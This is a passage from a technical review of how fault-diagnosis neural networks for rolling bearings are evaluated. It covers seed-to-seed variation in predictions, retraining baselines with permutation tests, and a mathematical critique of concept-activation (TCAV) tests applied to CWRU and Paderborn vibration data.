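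κ is little more informative when accuracy is just short of perfect than when it is perfect. Two models at 99.8% on 1,000 signals make two errors each, so κ can only be roughly 0, 0.5 or 1, depending on whether they share none, one or both. Klein and colleagues recommend a bootstrap confidence interval, calculated by repeatedly resampling the signals with replacement and recomputing κ. In their simulations, the intervals still spanned about 0.2 at 400 trials, and they were widest for classifiers close to perfect or close to failing completely. For fault classifiers, the bootstrap should probably resample whole bearings, because treating similar segments from one bearing as independent would make the interval too narrow.

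The obvious remedy is a harder test. Geirhos and colleagues used altered images because their method needs scores between chance and perfect. A bearing-wise split usually brings fault classifiers into that range, but some of the networks in the previous section fell to chance, where errors carry little information.

Another option is to compare the models' confidence. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) redefines ambiguity and discrepancy to count the examples whose predicted probability changes by at least a chosen amount δ. If two networks both label a recording as an outer-ring fault, one with a probability of 0.99 and the other with 0.60, a δ of 0.2 would count that as a conflict. *Measuring training variability from stochastic optimization using robust nonparametric testing* (2024) tests whether training runs that differ only in seed produce the same distribution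 of outputs before the final threshold is applied. Longer training can make a network more confident without changing which features it uses, so a difference in confidence may not reflect a difference in evidence.

### One hundred copies of the same network

Retraining a network with a new seed also changes its predictions, and Apicella and colleagues measured how much each source of randomness contributes. They varied the starting weights, the order in which the network receives the training data, and dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training. Only the starting weights differed in one pool of 100 networks, only the data order in a second, only the dropout pattern in a third, and all three in a fourth.

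They repeated this on five datasets with four batch sizes each, for a total of 80 pools and 8,000 trained networks. Three datasets are tables of numbers: ISOLET (617 acoustic features of spoken letters, 26 classes), handwritten digits (64 features) and Waveform (21 features, three classes). They used a plain network with two hidden layers of 256 units for these, and a 20-layer residual network for the two sets of small images, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST. The table gives the mean test accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation across the 100 copies, for batches of 32.

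| What differed between copies | ISOLET | Digits | Waveform | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 86.2 ± 1.6 | 95.4 ± 0.6 | 84.5 ± 1.3 | 86.7 ± 0.3 | 93.0 ± 0.2 |
| Data order | 86.4 ± 1.2 | 95.8 ± 0.3 | 83.2 ± 1.2 | 86.6 ± 0.3 | 92.9 ± 0.2 |
| Dropout | 86.3 ± 0.9 | 95.8 ± 0.3 | 83.2 ± 1.0 | 86.8 ± 0.3 | 92.9 ± 0.2 |
| All three | 86.4 ± 1.5 | 95.4 ± 0.6 | 84.3 ± 1.2 | 86.7 ± 0.4 | 93.1 ± 0.2 |

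Apicella and colleagues then measured three outcomes at ten tolerances between 0.1 and 3 percentage points. The first was the size of the Rashomon set. On the tabular data, varying the starting weights usually gave the smallest sets and varying the data order the largest. Differences in the spread of accuracies explain most of this. If accuracies follow a bell curve, the best of 100 copies lies about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. On ISOLET with a tolerance of 3 points, roughly a quarter of the copies with different starting weights would then be in the set, compared with about four fifths of those with different dropout patterns. On Fashion-MNIST, the source of randomness barely affected the size of the set.

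The second outcome was ambiguity, the share of test inputs on which at least two members of the set disagree. It mostly stayed below 20% on Fashion-MNIST but reached about 50% on CIFAR-10. Two CIFAR-10 networks with average accuracy could disagree on at most 29% of the images, so the 50% figure combines disagreements from several pairs. On the tabular data, different starting weights produced the highest ambiguity even though they often produced the smallest sets. Adding networks to a set can raise its ambiguity but never lower it, so the smaller sets make this difference in ambiguity look smaller than it is.

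For the third outcome, they compared attributions, which score how much each part of an input contributed to a prediction. They took pairs of networks that gave an input the same label, listed each network's highest-scoring 5, 10, 20 or 25% of features, and calculated the fraction of features that the two lists shared. Two lists that each contained a random 10% of the features would share a tenth of their entries on average. The overlap was generally lower when starting weights differed than when only data order or dropout did. This difference was clear on tabular data and weaker on images, and four attribution methods gave similar patterns.

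The three outcomes need not change together. Set size depends only on how many errors each copy makes. Ambiguity depends on which inputs the copies get wrong, and 100 copies with the same number of errors could all get the same inputs wrong or have no errors in common. Attribution overlap is measured only where two networks agree, so it can be low even when ambiguity is zero. Copies that share their starting weights seem to learn similar functions, with similar accuracies and errors, which would explain large sets with low ambiguity. Different starting weights make both the accuracies and the errors vary more.

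This result is limited because every pool that varied only data order or dropout used the same fixed starting weights. On Waveform, those pools average about a point lower than the pools with varied starting weights, perhaps because the fixed weights were a poor start. Different fixed weights might also have given a different spread. The tabular and image experiments also used different networks, so the weaker effects on images could come from the data or from the residual design.

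Other work confirms that models with similar performance can have different attributions. In *Rashomon in the Streets*, Spieker, Betten and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict a car's actions from a description of the traffic around it, and measured how similarly models with near-equal performance ranked the input features. Agreement averaged 0.32 among 100 boosted-tree models and 0.07 among 32 graph neural networks, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). Because even two graph networks hardly agree, low agreement between a graph network and a tree model would be weak evidence that the difference in design caused it.

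In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) used formal verification to select decision-making networks that behaved identically in every relevant state of a simulated environment. The rankings of input features still differed between some of these networks. The rankings come from gradients, which measure how the output would respond to small changes in the input. They can differ because networks that match at every state that occurs can still respond differently to inputs between those states.

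### The retraining baseline

A difference between a ResNet and a transformer is evidence about their designs only if it exceeds the difference between two ResNets or two transformers. The retraining baseline is the difference found between copies of one architecture trained with different seeds. To measure it, researchers can proceed as follows:

1. Fix one bearing-wise split, and tune each architecture with the same effort.
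2. Train several copies of each architecture, changing the starting weights, data order and any dropout pattern every time. Apicella and colleagues' results suggest that changing the data order alone would make the baseline too low.
3. Keep the copies whose accuracies lie within a tolerance chosen in advance.
4. Compute the disagreement for every pair of copies, and average it within architecture A, within architecture B, and between the two.
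5. Subtract the average of the two within-architecture values from the between-architecture value, and test whether the excess is larger than chance would produce.

In symbols, the excess is

E = d_AB − (d_AA + d_BB)/2

For a given signal, let a_c be the share of A's copies that output class c, and b_c the share of B's copies. With many copies, E equals the average over all signals of ½ Σ_c (a_c − b_c)². Each signal's value is 1 if all of A's copies give one label and all of B's give another, and 0 if both architectures split their answers in the same proportions, even if individual copies often disagree.

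Suppose, using invented numbers, that a laboratory trains five ResNets and five transformers, and all ten score about 95% on 1,000 signals from new bearings. Pairs of ResNets disagree on 42 signals on average, pairs of transformers on 50, and mixed pairs on 61. The baseline for same-architecture pairs is the mean of 42 and 50, or 46, so mixed pairs disagree on only 15 more signals. A researcher who had trained only one network of each kind would not have this baseline and might attribute all 61 disagreements to the architectures.

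A permutation test can check whether an excess of 15 could be due to chance. It divides the ten networks into two groups of five in every possible way and recomputes E each time. There are 126 distinct groupings, so if the true one gives the largest excess, the p-value is 1/126, or 0.008. The test has to shuffle networks rather than pairs, because the 45 pairs reuse the same ten networks and are not independent. With four copies of each architecture, the smallest possible p-value is 1/35, or 0.029. With three copies it is 0.1, so three seeds per architecture cannot reach the usual 5% threshold.

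The size of the excess matters as well as its p-value. In *Your Model is Overconfident, and Other Lies We Tell Ourselves* (2025), language classifiers built on the same pretrained model gave matching answers more often than those built on different ones. The p-value on one dataset was below 10⁻⁴⁴, but the effect size was only 51.2%, where 50% means no effect. Conclusions from a fixed split also apply only to the bearings in its test set, so the whole procedure needs to be repeated on other splits.

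*No One Representation to Rule Them All* (Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk, 2021) compared a ResNet-50 image classifier that was 76.5% accurate with other networks of similar accuracy, and counted the images that exactly one network in each pair classified correctly. The last column of the table converts these counts to error consistency.

| Second network | Accuracy | Exactly one correct | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
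| ResNet-50, retrained | 76.20% | 8.50% | 0.76 |
| ResNet-50, dropout setting 0.7 | 74.48% | 10.58% | 0.71 |
| DenseNet-121 | 75.57% | 10.76% | 0.70 |
| Vision transformer (ViT-B/16) | 74.55% | 14.72% | 0.60 |

Retraining alone produced almost four fifths as many mismatches as switching to a DenseNet, and more than half as many as switching to a transformer. All 17 other architectures trained or collected in this accuracy range differed from the ResNet more than its retrained copy did, so architecture probably matters. But there was only one retrained copy, which is not enough to measure how much the baseline varies. The ResNet with heavy dropout differed from the original nearly as much as the DenseNet did, so the training settings need as much care as the seeds.

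### What repeated training has shown for fault classifiers

No published study of fault classifiers seems to have compared individual predictions across repeated training runs, within or between architectures. Some studies repeat the training but compare only scores. For example, *Deep Learning Algorithms for Rotating Machinery Intelligent Diagnosis* (2020), an open benchmark, reports the mean and maximum accuracy of each network.

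Shamim, Nuruzzaman and colleagues (2026), in *Leakage-Robust Evaluation and Data-Scale Sensitivity of Attention-Enhanced Multi-Task Learning*, come closer to a retraining baseline. They trained five architectures with five seeds each on one fixed split of simulated jet-engine data. Scores differed more between architectures than between seeds, and the choice of architecture accounted for about 63% of the variance in F1 scores. Two of the designs had almost the same accuracy, at 84.12% and 84.20%. Comparing their individual predictions would be informative because their accuracy was so close, and the networks needed for the comparison already existed.

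They also trained one of these designs on vibration from a bearing that ran until it failed. When they split overlapping windows of the recording at random, the average over five seeds was 99.90%, with a standard deviation of 0.20 points. When they kept separate stretches of the recording for testing, the average fell to 30.00% and the standard deviation rose to 15.49 points. Leakage between training and test data can therefore hide the effect of retraining as well as differences between designs.

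The 15-point spread is nevertheless a poor estimate of the baseline for fault classifiers. Shamim and colleagues assigned the three classes, which were stages of the bearing's life, by position in the recording, and the test set had only 84 windows. The average accuracy of 30% is about what guessing among three classes would give. In the final version of the experiment, accuracies ranged from 20.2% to 52.4%, and the spread may mostly reflect which class each failed network predicted most often.

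A proper baseline for the five designs that Decker and colleagues compared would take only 30 training runs for each split of the bearings, with six seeds per design. Five designs make ten pairs, and testing all ten requires a stricter threshold, 0.005 under the common Bonferroni correction. Five seeds per design are too few, because the smallest p-value they can produce is 0.008. Six seeds lower that minimum to 1/462, or about 0.002.

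## Testing five networks for physical vibration concepts

When two networks score close to 100% on the CWRU recordings, their predictions are almost identical, so comparing them shows very little about how either network works. Decker and colleagues therefore examined the networks' activations. They presented the study at an industrial informatics conference in July 2023 and described it as, to their knowledge, the first rigorous use of concept-based explanation on industrial vibration signals. They wanted to know whether a network that predicts an outer-ring fault is sensitive to strikes at the outer ring's fault frequency, which a vibration engineer would look for. Scoring the importance of individual samples can't easily answer this, because a strike rate is a property of a whole stretch of signal.

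### Concept activation vectors

The method comes from image recognition. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, wanted to measure how much stripes matter when a network classifies a picture as a zebra. No unit in the network has the label "stripes", so they defined the concept by example, with one set of striped pictures and another of random pictures. The test then has five steps:

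1. Run both sets through the network and record the activations in one layer.
2. Train a linear classifier to separate the two groups of activations. Its boundary is a flat surface in the space of activations.
3. Take the normal of that boundary, the direction at right angles to it, pointing towards the striped examples. Scaled to length 1, this is the concept activation vector (CAV), written v below.
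4. For each zebra picture, calculate whether the zebra score would rise if the activations moved slightly along v.
5. Report the share of zebra pictures for which it would rise. This is the TCAV score.

Let a(x) be the layer's activations for input x, and let F_c be the score for class c as a function of those activations. The sensitivity in step 4 is a directional derivative:

S_c(x) = lim_(ε→0) [ F_c(a(x) + εv) − F_c(a(x)) ] / ε = ∇F_c(a(x)) · v

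For a set X of inputs from class c, the TCAV score is

TCAV_c = |{ x ∈ X : S_c(x) > 0 }| / |X|

Suppose the layer has only two units and the CAV is (0.8, 0.6). If the gradient of the zebra score for one picture is (2, −1), the sensitivity is 1.6 − 0.6 = 1.0, so the picture counts towards the TCAV score. Another picture with a gradient of (1, −2) has a sensitivity of 0.8 − 1.2 = −0.4 and doesn't count.

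Because the score uses only the sign of each sensitivity, a sensitivity of 0.001 counts as much as one of 10. A score of 90% therefore means that the concept shifts the network's output in the same direction for most inputs, though the effect may be weak.

Any two sets of examples produce a CAV, even two sets of random pictures. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure with new random examples, typically 500 times, and use a t-test to check whether the average score differs from 50%. A score well below 50% also indicates an effect, because moving towards the concept then lowers the class score for most inputs.

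### Simulating the concept

Anyone can collect photographs of stripes, but it is hard to find recordings that share a strike rate and nothing else. Recordings of one damaged bearing also have the same resonance, the same housing and the same background noise. Decker and colleagues avoided this problem by simulating their examples with the impulse-train model. Their algorithm takes six inputs: the strike rate f_char, the resonance frequency f_res, the strength of the strikes a, the decay time τ, the noise level σ and a time offset t₀. The ringing after each strike, h(t), is the same decaying oscillation as before. The strikes are now all equally strong, and the offset shifts them in time:

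i(t) = Σₖ a δ(t − k/f_char + t₀)

The simulated signal also contains Gaussian noise ε(t) with variance σ²:

x_vib(t) = h(t) * i(t) + ε(t)

In the positive examples for outer-ring faults, f_char is fixed at the BPFO for the given shaft speed and the other five inputs vary. The positive examples for inner-ring faults use the BPFI instead. In the negative examples, the other five inputs still vary, but f_char is drawn at random from an interval, so the ringing is of the same kind but the strikes usually come at the wrong rate.

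These negatives make the test much more specific. If they had been pure noise, the CAV might have represented only the presence of ringing. Kim and colleagues similarly contrast related concepts, such as striped and dotted textures, and call the result a relative CAV.

It also makes the two sets harder to separate. Suppose the only useful quantity in a network's last hidden layer were the number of strikes in the segment, and the correct rate lay in the middle of the random interval. (Decker and colleagues don't give the interval.) Half the negatives would then have too few strikes and half too many. A linear classifier can set only one threshold on this number, so at best it would get all the positives and half the negatives right, an accuracy of 75%. For the classifier to do better, the layer would need more selective features, such as one unit that becomes active above the correct rate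 and another that becomes active below it.

The simulation leaves out some features of real faults. Its strikes are perfectly regular, with no slip, and equally strong, so the inner-ring examples lack the once-per-turn rise and fall in strength. The simulated concept is therefore a poorer match for real inner-ring faults. Lessmeier and colleagues note that this modulation usually makes inner-ring damage harder to detect than outer-ring damage.

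### The networks and the data

Decker and colleagues trained each of the five designs (LeNet, AlexNet, ResNet, DenseNet and the vision transformer) on each of four datasets, producing 20 trained networks. Each network had to distinguish healthy bearings, inner-ring faults and outer-ring faults.

| Dataset | Contents | Segment length | Shaft speeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CWRU3000 | CWRU drive-end recordings, without ball faults | 3,000 samples (62.5 ms) | 4 |
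| CWRU9000 | The same recordings | 9,000 samples (187.5 ms) | 4 |
| PB artificial | Paderborn healthy bearings and artificial damage | 16,000 samples (250 ms) | 2 |
| PB realistic | Paderborn healthy bearings and real damage | 16,000 samples (250 ms) | 2 |

They cut the recordings into non-overlapping segments and divided each dataset into 60% training, 20% validation and 20% test data. They trained every network for 50 epochs (passes through the training data) and used the validation loss to select the final version. They don't report splitting the data by bearing and say only that they followed common practice. The training and test sets therefore probably shared bearings, and the accuracies may partly reflect leakage.

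For the concept tests, they chose 100 real signals at random for each combination of fault type and shaft speed. Each CWRU dataset has eight such combinations and each Paderborn dataset has four, for a total of 24. For every combination, they simulated 200 positive and 200 negative examples, trained the linear classifier and computed the TCAV score. They did this ten times, with new simulated examples each time, and reported the averages.

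They took all activations from the last hidden layer because concepts tend to be easier to separate in later layers. They used Captum, an open-source library for interpreting neural networks, for the calculations. By default, Captum trains the linear classifier on about two thirds of the concept examples and measures its accuracy on the rest. With 400 examples, that leaves 132 for testing.

### Only ResNet and DenseNet clearly separate the concepts

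A CAV means little if the linear classifier can't separate the examples, so Decker and colleagues checked this before computing any scores. They found that the concepts were clearly separable on all four datasets only in ResNet and DenseNet, so they excluded LeNet, AlexNet and the transformer from the rest of the analysis.

The excluded networks were no worse at classifying faults. All five networks reached high accuracy on CWRU at both segment lengths. Accuracy was generally lower on the Paderborn data, especially for LeNet, DenseNet and ResNet. The two networks that separated the concepts were therefore less accurate there than AlexNet and the transformer, which did not separate them. Decker and colleagues concluded that a network can perform well without representing the concepts in a linearly separable form.

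This is the study's best evidence that equally accurate networks differ internally. However, it covers only the features the networks encode and doesn't show which features they use to classify faults.

Decker and colleagues suggest that skip connections, which carry a layer's input past later layers, make the concepts easier to separate. ResNet and DenseNet both have them, but so does the vision transformer. Its original design, introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020), has a skip connection after every block. If skip connections were enough, the transformer should have separated the concepts too.

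Averaging over positions fits the results better. *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (2020) points out that the fully connected layers at the end of a convolutional network make its output depend on where a pattern occurs. Global average pooling, the averaging step at the end of a standard residual network, can remove that dependence. The table shows which of these properties each of the five networks has in its standard version.

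| Network | Skip connections | Averages over positions before the output | Concepts clearly separable |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | No | No | No |
| AlexNet | No | No | No |
| ResNet | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| DenseNet | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Vision transformer | Yes | No | No |

The simulation varies the time offset t₀, so two positive examples can have the same strike rate but bursts at different points in the segment. Averaging over positions should make their activations similar. In LeNet or AlexNet, the shift sends the bursts to different inputs of the fully connected layers, so activations for the same strike rate may be widely scattered. The standard vision transformer adds a position code to every patch and classifies from a separate token, without averaging over the patches.

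Five networks are too few to settle the matter, and the one-dimensional versions may differ from the standard ones. A direct test would be to train ResNets with all four combinations of skip connections and averaging, present or absent, and compare how well each separates the concepts. An untrained ResNet would be a useful control because it also averages over positions. If it separated the concepts too, their separability would be due mainly to the architecture and would show little about what the network learned from bearing data.

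### DenseNet scores higher than ResNet on the CWRU data

On both CWRU datasets, DenseNet had a higher TCAV score than ResNet for every fault type and shaft speed (16 comparisons in total), although their test accuracy was almost the same. Decker and colleagues argue that sensitivity to the correct fault frequency is desirable because it agrees with engineering knowledge, and that the scores are therefore a reason to prefer DenseNet in practice.

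When two models are equally accurate, it is sensible to prefer the one that responds to a known physical sign of the fault. Checking this requires no new recordings or retraining. But the evidence for DenseNet is weaker than it looks from 16 wins out of 16.

The 16 comparisons involve only four trained networks, one ResNet and one DenseNet for each segment length. The four shaft speeds also do not provide four independent tests, because the simulated outer-ring examples must be nearly the same at each speed. The BPFO barely changes across the CWRU speed range, so a 3,000-sample segment contains between 6.4 and 6.7 outer-ring strikes at every speed.

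The ten repeats don't help with this problem, because they change the simulated examples but keep the same trained networks. They show how much a score depends on random variation in the simulation. The study has no retraining baseline for its TCAV scores, so it is unknown how much a score would change if the same DenseNet were trained again with a new seed. Training five copies of each design on each dataset and applying the permutation test from the previous section to their scores would help show whether the gap between DenseNet and ResNet exceeds that baseline.

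The structure of the output layer raises a further difficulty. In standard versions of both networks, each class score is a weighted sum of the activations in the last hidden layer:

F_c(a) = w_c · a + b_c

The gradient of this score is w_c for every input, so the sensitivity w_c · v is the same for all 100 signals. Each CAV must therefore give a TCAV score of exactly 0 or 100%, and the average over ten repeats must be a multiple of 10%. This average measures how often a new set of simulated examples yields a CAV with positive sensitivity, and gives no information about the share of real signals that respond to the concept.

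The signs can differ between signals if the calculation uses class probabilities. With p_j as the probability of class j, the sensitivity becomes

S_c(x) = p_c Σⱼ p_j (w_c − w_j) · v

This depends on the input through the probabilities. Decker and colleagues call the outputs only "scores", so they may have used either probabilities or unnormalised scores. With unnormalised scores, an average of 80% would mean that eight of the ten CAVs gave a positive sensitivity. Kim and colleagues' t-test would then give t = 2.25 and a p-value of about 0.051, slightly above the usual 0.05 threshold even before correcting for multiple tests.

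Decker and colleagues also describe DenseNet as showing stronger sensitivity, which the score doesn't measure. A network whose output barely changes along the CAV can score 100%, and one with large sensitivities of mixed sign can score 50%. Captum also computes a magnitude score, which gives larger sensitivities more weight:

magnitude score = Σ max(S_c(x), 0) / Σ |S_c(x)|

Even this measure is a proportion, so multiplying every sensitivity by ten would not change it. To compare the strength of the effect in two networks, a researcher would have to report the sensitivities themselves on a common scale. Each could be given as the change in the probability of an outer-ring fault for a move as long as the typical distance between positive and negative examples.

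A high score on CWRU also can't show whether a network relates the strike rate to the shaft speed or has learned a fixed rate for each fault, because either kind of network would be sensitive to the simulated concept at all four speeds.

An engineer choosing a model would get more direct evidence from performance on new bearings than from concept scores. In Vieira and colleagues' bearing-wise tests on the Ottawa data, a densely connected network beat a residual one on raw signals. This agrees with the concept scores, but the results varied widely across splits, and the two networks were different from the ones Decker and colleagues trained. The preference for DenseNet is therefore little more than a reasonable tie-breaker.

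### Low scores on artificial damage

On the Paderborn bearings with artificial damage, both networks' TCAV scores were mostly near or significantly below 50%. The linear classifier could still separate the concepts in both networks' activations. Decker and colleagues concluded that the networks encoded the vibration concepts but relied on other patterns to classify these signals.

The type of damage makes this result more surprising. According to Lessmeier and colleagues, all 12 artificially damaged bearings have a single, localised defect. The impulse-train model should describe such defects better than real wear, so if the networks used strike rates anywhere in the Paderborn data, it would probably be on these bearings.

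A network could also use other clues to tell which ring is damaged. Seven bearings have outer-ring damage and five have inner-ring damage, but the workshop drilled holes only into outer rings. The damaged inner rings have either a spark-eroded trench or engraved pits. A drilled hole has abrupt edges and is up to 3 mm across, so the ringing it causes may differ from that of an engraved pit. A network could correctly label three of the seven outer-ring bearings from this difference alone. With only 12 damaged bearings, it could also learn to recognise each one.

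However, a low score can also arise in a network that uses the physically correct rule. On the Paderborn recordings, that rule has to take account of the shaft speed, because the fault frequencies overlap across the two speeds:

| Shaft speed | Outer-ring strikes per second | Inner-ring strikes per second |
|---|---|---|
| 900 rpm | about 46 | about 74 |
| 1500 rpm | about 76 | about 123 |

The simulated signals contain no sign of the shaft speed, because they have no vibration at the shaft frequency and their inner-ring examples lack the once-per-turn swelling. A network that had learned the number of strikes per turn might therefore not respond consistently to them. Decker and colleagues' conclusion that the networks used other patterns is plausible, but the scores can't rule out that the networks had learned the number of strikes per turn.

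Scores far below 50% are harder to explain in either case. They mean that moving the activations towards the correct strike rate makes the correct class less likely. This could happen if the simulated signals are so unlike the real ones that a direction found using simulated signals represents something different in real signals.

### Outer and inner rings differ on real damage

On the bearings with real damage, DenseNet's TCAV score was about 80% for outer-ring faults at both speeds and much lower for inner-ring faults. Its recall was also higher for outer-ring faults, at 89% (1,013 of 1,136 signals), than for inner-ring faults, at 60% (772 of 1,289).

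Decker and colleagues suggest that DenseNet detects outer-ring faults well because it uses the correct vibration pattern for them, and misses many inner-ring faults because it makes little use of the corresponding pattern. If so, the TCAV scores revealed a specific defect in the model that a developer could try to fix.

The match between score and recall is weak support for this, because it comes from only two fault types in one trained network. If the scores were unrelated to recall, the fault type with the higher score would still have the higher recall half the time. The study's other results also suggest that there is no general link. ResNet had lower scores than DenseNet on CWRU at almost the same accuracy, and on the Paderborn data AlexNet and the transformer were more accurate than DenseNet, although neither clearly separated the concepts.

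Part of the gap in the scores may arise because the simulated examples lack the once-per-turn swelling, an omission that affects only the inner-ring concept. Overlap between speeds may also contribute. The simulated examples for an inner-ring fault at 900 rpm have almost the same strike rate as those for an outer-ring fault at 1500 rpm, so their CAVs should point in similar directions. If moving in that direction makes DenseNet more likely to report an outer-ring fault, as the 80% score suggests, it may well make an inner-ring report less likely. A high outer-ring score at 1500 rpm would then accompany a low inner-ring score at 900 rpm. The overlap can't explain the low inner-ring score at 1500 rpm, where the strike rate is 123 per second, because none of the outer-ring faults has a similar rate.

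The low recall for inner-ring faults may have a cause unrelated to vibration concepts. Vieira and colleagues' convolutional network reached a near-perfect AUROC when tested on later parts of the Paderborn recordings it was trained on. AUROC and recall are different measures, and the two studies selected different bearings, but a recall of 60% is surprisingly low if the training and test data shared recordings. DenseNet may have trained poorly on this dataset. The labels could also have contributed, since three bearings had damage on both rings and Decker and colleagues don't say how they labelled them.

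A modified simulation could test some of these explanations. Replacing the constant strike strength a with

a(t) = a₀ [1 + m cos(2π f t)]

where f is the shaft frequency and m is between 0 and 1, would make the strikes swell and fade once per turn. If DenseNet's inner-ring score rose sharply with these examples, the original low score would have been mainly a product of the simulation. If it stayed low, the claim that DenseNet neglects the physical pattern would be stronger. Decker and colleagues themselves recommend more sophisticated signal models for future concepts.

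### Later work

Concept tests remain uncommon in this field. Tang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Rotating Machinery Fault Diagnosis*, sort methods for explaining trained fault classifiers into maps of the signal regions that activate a class and scores for each feature's contribution. They have no category for concept tests, but they excluded conference papers, including the one in which Decker and colleagues published theirs. Holzapfel, Posada Moreno and Trimpe (2026), in *CENDRe*, have since extracted concepts automatically from networks trained on CWRU and Paderborn data, without specifying them in advance.

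Another option is to build the fault frequency into the training. *A Multi-level Information Integration Framework for Physically Verifiable Fault Diagnosis* (2026) describes a network with an extra output that predicts the fault frequency alongside the class. For a healthy bearing, this output has to predict the shaft frequency. An engineer can compare the predicted frequency with the value calculated from the bearing's geometry.

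A network could appear to succeed at this task by identifying the class and outputting a typical frequency for it. To discourage this, the researchers stretch signals in time during training, so that the correct frequency varies within each class. If they do this by resampling, however, the pitch of the ringing changes by the same factor as the strike rate, and a network could estimate the stretch factor from the ringing. Even an accurate prediction shows only that the network encodes the fault frequency, which may not be one of its decision features.

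## Checking whether a concept score can be trusted

DenseNet's TCAV score of about 80% for real outer-ring damage on the Paderborn data may not mean that four out of five recordings respond to the correct strike rate. That interpretation fails, for the reason given in the previous section, if Decker and colleagues differentiated unnormalised class scores (logits) in networks with a standard output layer.

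### What the score measures at the last hidden layer

With logits, the sensitivity at this layer is w_c · v for every signal, where w_c holds the output weights for class c and v is the CAV. Each CAV therefore scores either 0 or 100%. For this reason, *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) does not run the test on layers with no nonlinear step after them.

The 100 real recordings would then not affect DenseNet's score, which would stay at 80% even if they were replaced with healthy recordings or pure noise.

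The number of simulated examples would have an influence. Suppose that w_c · v varies from one CAV to the next along a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation s. The share of positive values is Φ(m/s), so a score of 80% corresponds to m = 0.84s. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Activation Vectors*, derive the spread for CAVs computed as the difference between the mean activations of the two example sets. If the sets have n₁ and n₂ examples and covariances Σ₁ and Σ₂, the covariance of the CAV is

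Cov(v) = Σ₁/n₁ + Σ₂/n₂

Simulating four times as many examples of each kind would halve s and double m/s to 1.68, raising the score from 80% to 95% with no change to the network. Decker and colleagues trained a linear classifier instead of subtracting means, but its CAVs should also vary less as the sets grow. DenseNet may therefore have scored higher than ResNet on the CWRU data because its CAVs were less noisy, not because the concept affected its output more.

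The calculation is different for probabilities. The softmax function turns the logits z_k into probabilities:

p_c = exp(z_c) / Σ_k exp(z_k)

Its derivative with respect to z_k is p_c(1 − p_c) when k = c and −p_c p_k otherwise. Multiplying each derivative by w_k, the gradient of z_k, and adding them up gives the gradient with respect to the activations:

∇p_c = p_c (w_c − Σ_k p_k w_k)

Because the probabilities sum to 1, this leads to the sensitivity given in the previous section:

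S_c(x) = ∇p_c · v = p_c Σ_k p_k (w_c − w_k) · v

The score's sign can depend on which class the network ranks second. Suppose a small move along the CAV raises the outer-ring logit at a rate of 1 and the inner-ring logit at a rate of 2, and leaves the healthy logit unchanged. The table compares two outer-ring recordings that the network classifies with the same confidence.

| Recording | Outer ring | Healthy | Inner ring | Sensitivity of the outer-ring probability |
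|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.90 × (0.08 × 1 − 0.02 × 1) = +0.054 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.90 × (0.02 × 1 − 0.08 × 1) = −0.054 |

Recording A counts towards the TCAV score and recording B doesn't, although the outer-ring logit responds identically in both. In this example, a score of 80% would mean that "healthy" was the runner-up for 80% of the outer-ring recordings. That shows which classes the network comes close to confusing, but it provides little evidence about the strike rate.

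A single CAV can give an intermediate score only if it raises one rival class's logit more than the correct class's and another rival's less. If it raises the correct class's logit most, every term in the sum is positive or zero, so the score is 100%. With only two classes, the score is always 0 or 100%, even when it is computed from probabilities.

Researchers can avoid the problem by testing an earlier layer that is followed by a nonlinear step. At the last layer, they could report the values of (w_outer − w_healthy) · v and (w_outer − w_inner) · v, with their spread over concept sets. These values would show whether the concept helps the network detect a fault, distinguish outer-ring from inner-ring faults, or both.

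### Why failed separation does not show that a concept is absent

The bearing study excluded LeNet, AlexNet and the vision transformer because a linear classifier could not clearly separate the simulated concepts in their activations. The usual explanation for such a failure, given in *FastCAV* (Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues, 2025), is that the model has not adequately learned the concept, but there are at least three others.

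The network may encode the concept in a curved form. Suppose two units in a middle layer respond to strikes at the BPFO, and their activations are A cos φ and A sin φ, where φ is the position in the cycle at which the segment begins, expressed as an angle. Because the simulation varies the time offset, the positive examples would be spread around a circle of radius A. If the negative examples all lay near its centre, the best straight boundary would pass just beside the centre and classify all the negatives but only half the positives correctly, an accuracy of 75%. The sum of the two squared activations would separate the sets perfectly, and later layers could compute it.

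Some variants of the method allow for this. Concept activation regions replace the flat boundary with a curved one, and Concept Gradient uses a nonlinear function to represent the concept. However, a flexible enough classifier could compute the strike rate itself from activations that only pass on the raw signal. Researchers would also need to run the classifier on an untrained copy of the network to check how much of its success depends on the network's training.

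A curved form is a less useful explanation at the last hidden layer, since the network can only apply a linear function there. But the network may have used the concept in an earlier layer and then discarded it. Kim and colleagues found that classifiers could separate simple concepts such as colours throughout an image network, while objects and people became easier to separate in later layers. Nicolson and colleagues found the opposite trend in a skin-cancer network, where dark corners and dark borders in the photographs were harder to separate in later layers. A fault classifier could sort signals by strike rate in a middle layer and pass on little more than "outer ring". Simulated faults with 100 and 107 strikes a second might then produce almost the same activations in the last hidden layer, and the concept test would fail even though the network uses the strike rate.

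The third explanation is that the simulated signals are too unlike the recordings. A network trained on real machines may respond similarly to all the simulated signals, whatever their strike rate. An easy check is to have LeNet classify the simulated faults. If it labels them all as healthy, the failed separation is weak evidence of how it processes real faults.

The choice of negative examples also matters. For medical concepts in the skin-cancer network, Nicolson and colleagues' classifiers reached only 50–65% accuracy with random images as negatives, but 60–75% with images that experts had labelled as lacking the concept. The network and positive examples were the same in both cases. Schnoor and colleagues describe this dependence on a fairly arbitrary negative set as a weakness that earlier work had largely overlooked. They also show that deliberately manipulating a CAV can push TCAV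 scores towards 0 or 100%.

### Layers, entangled concepts and position

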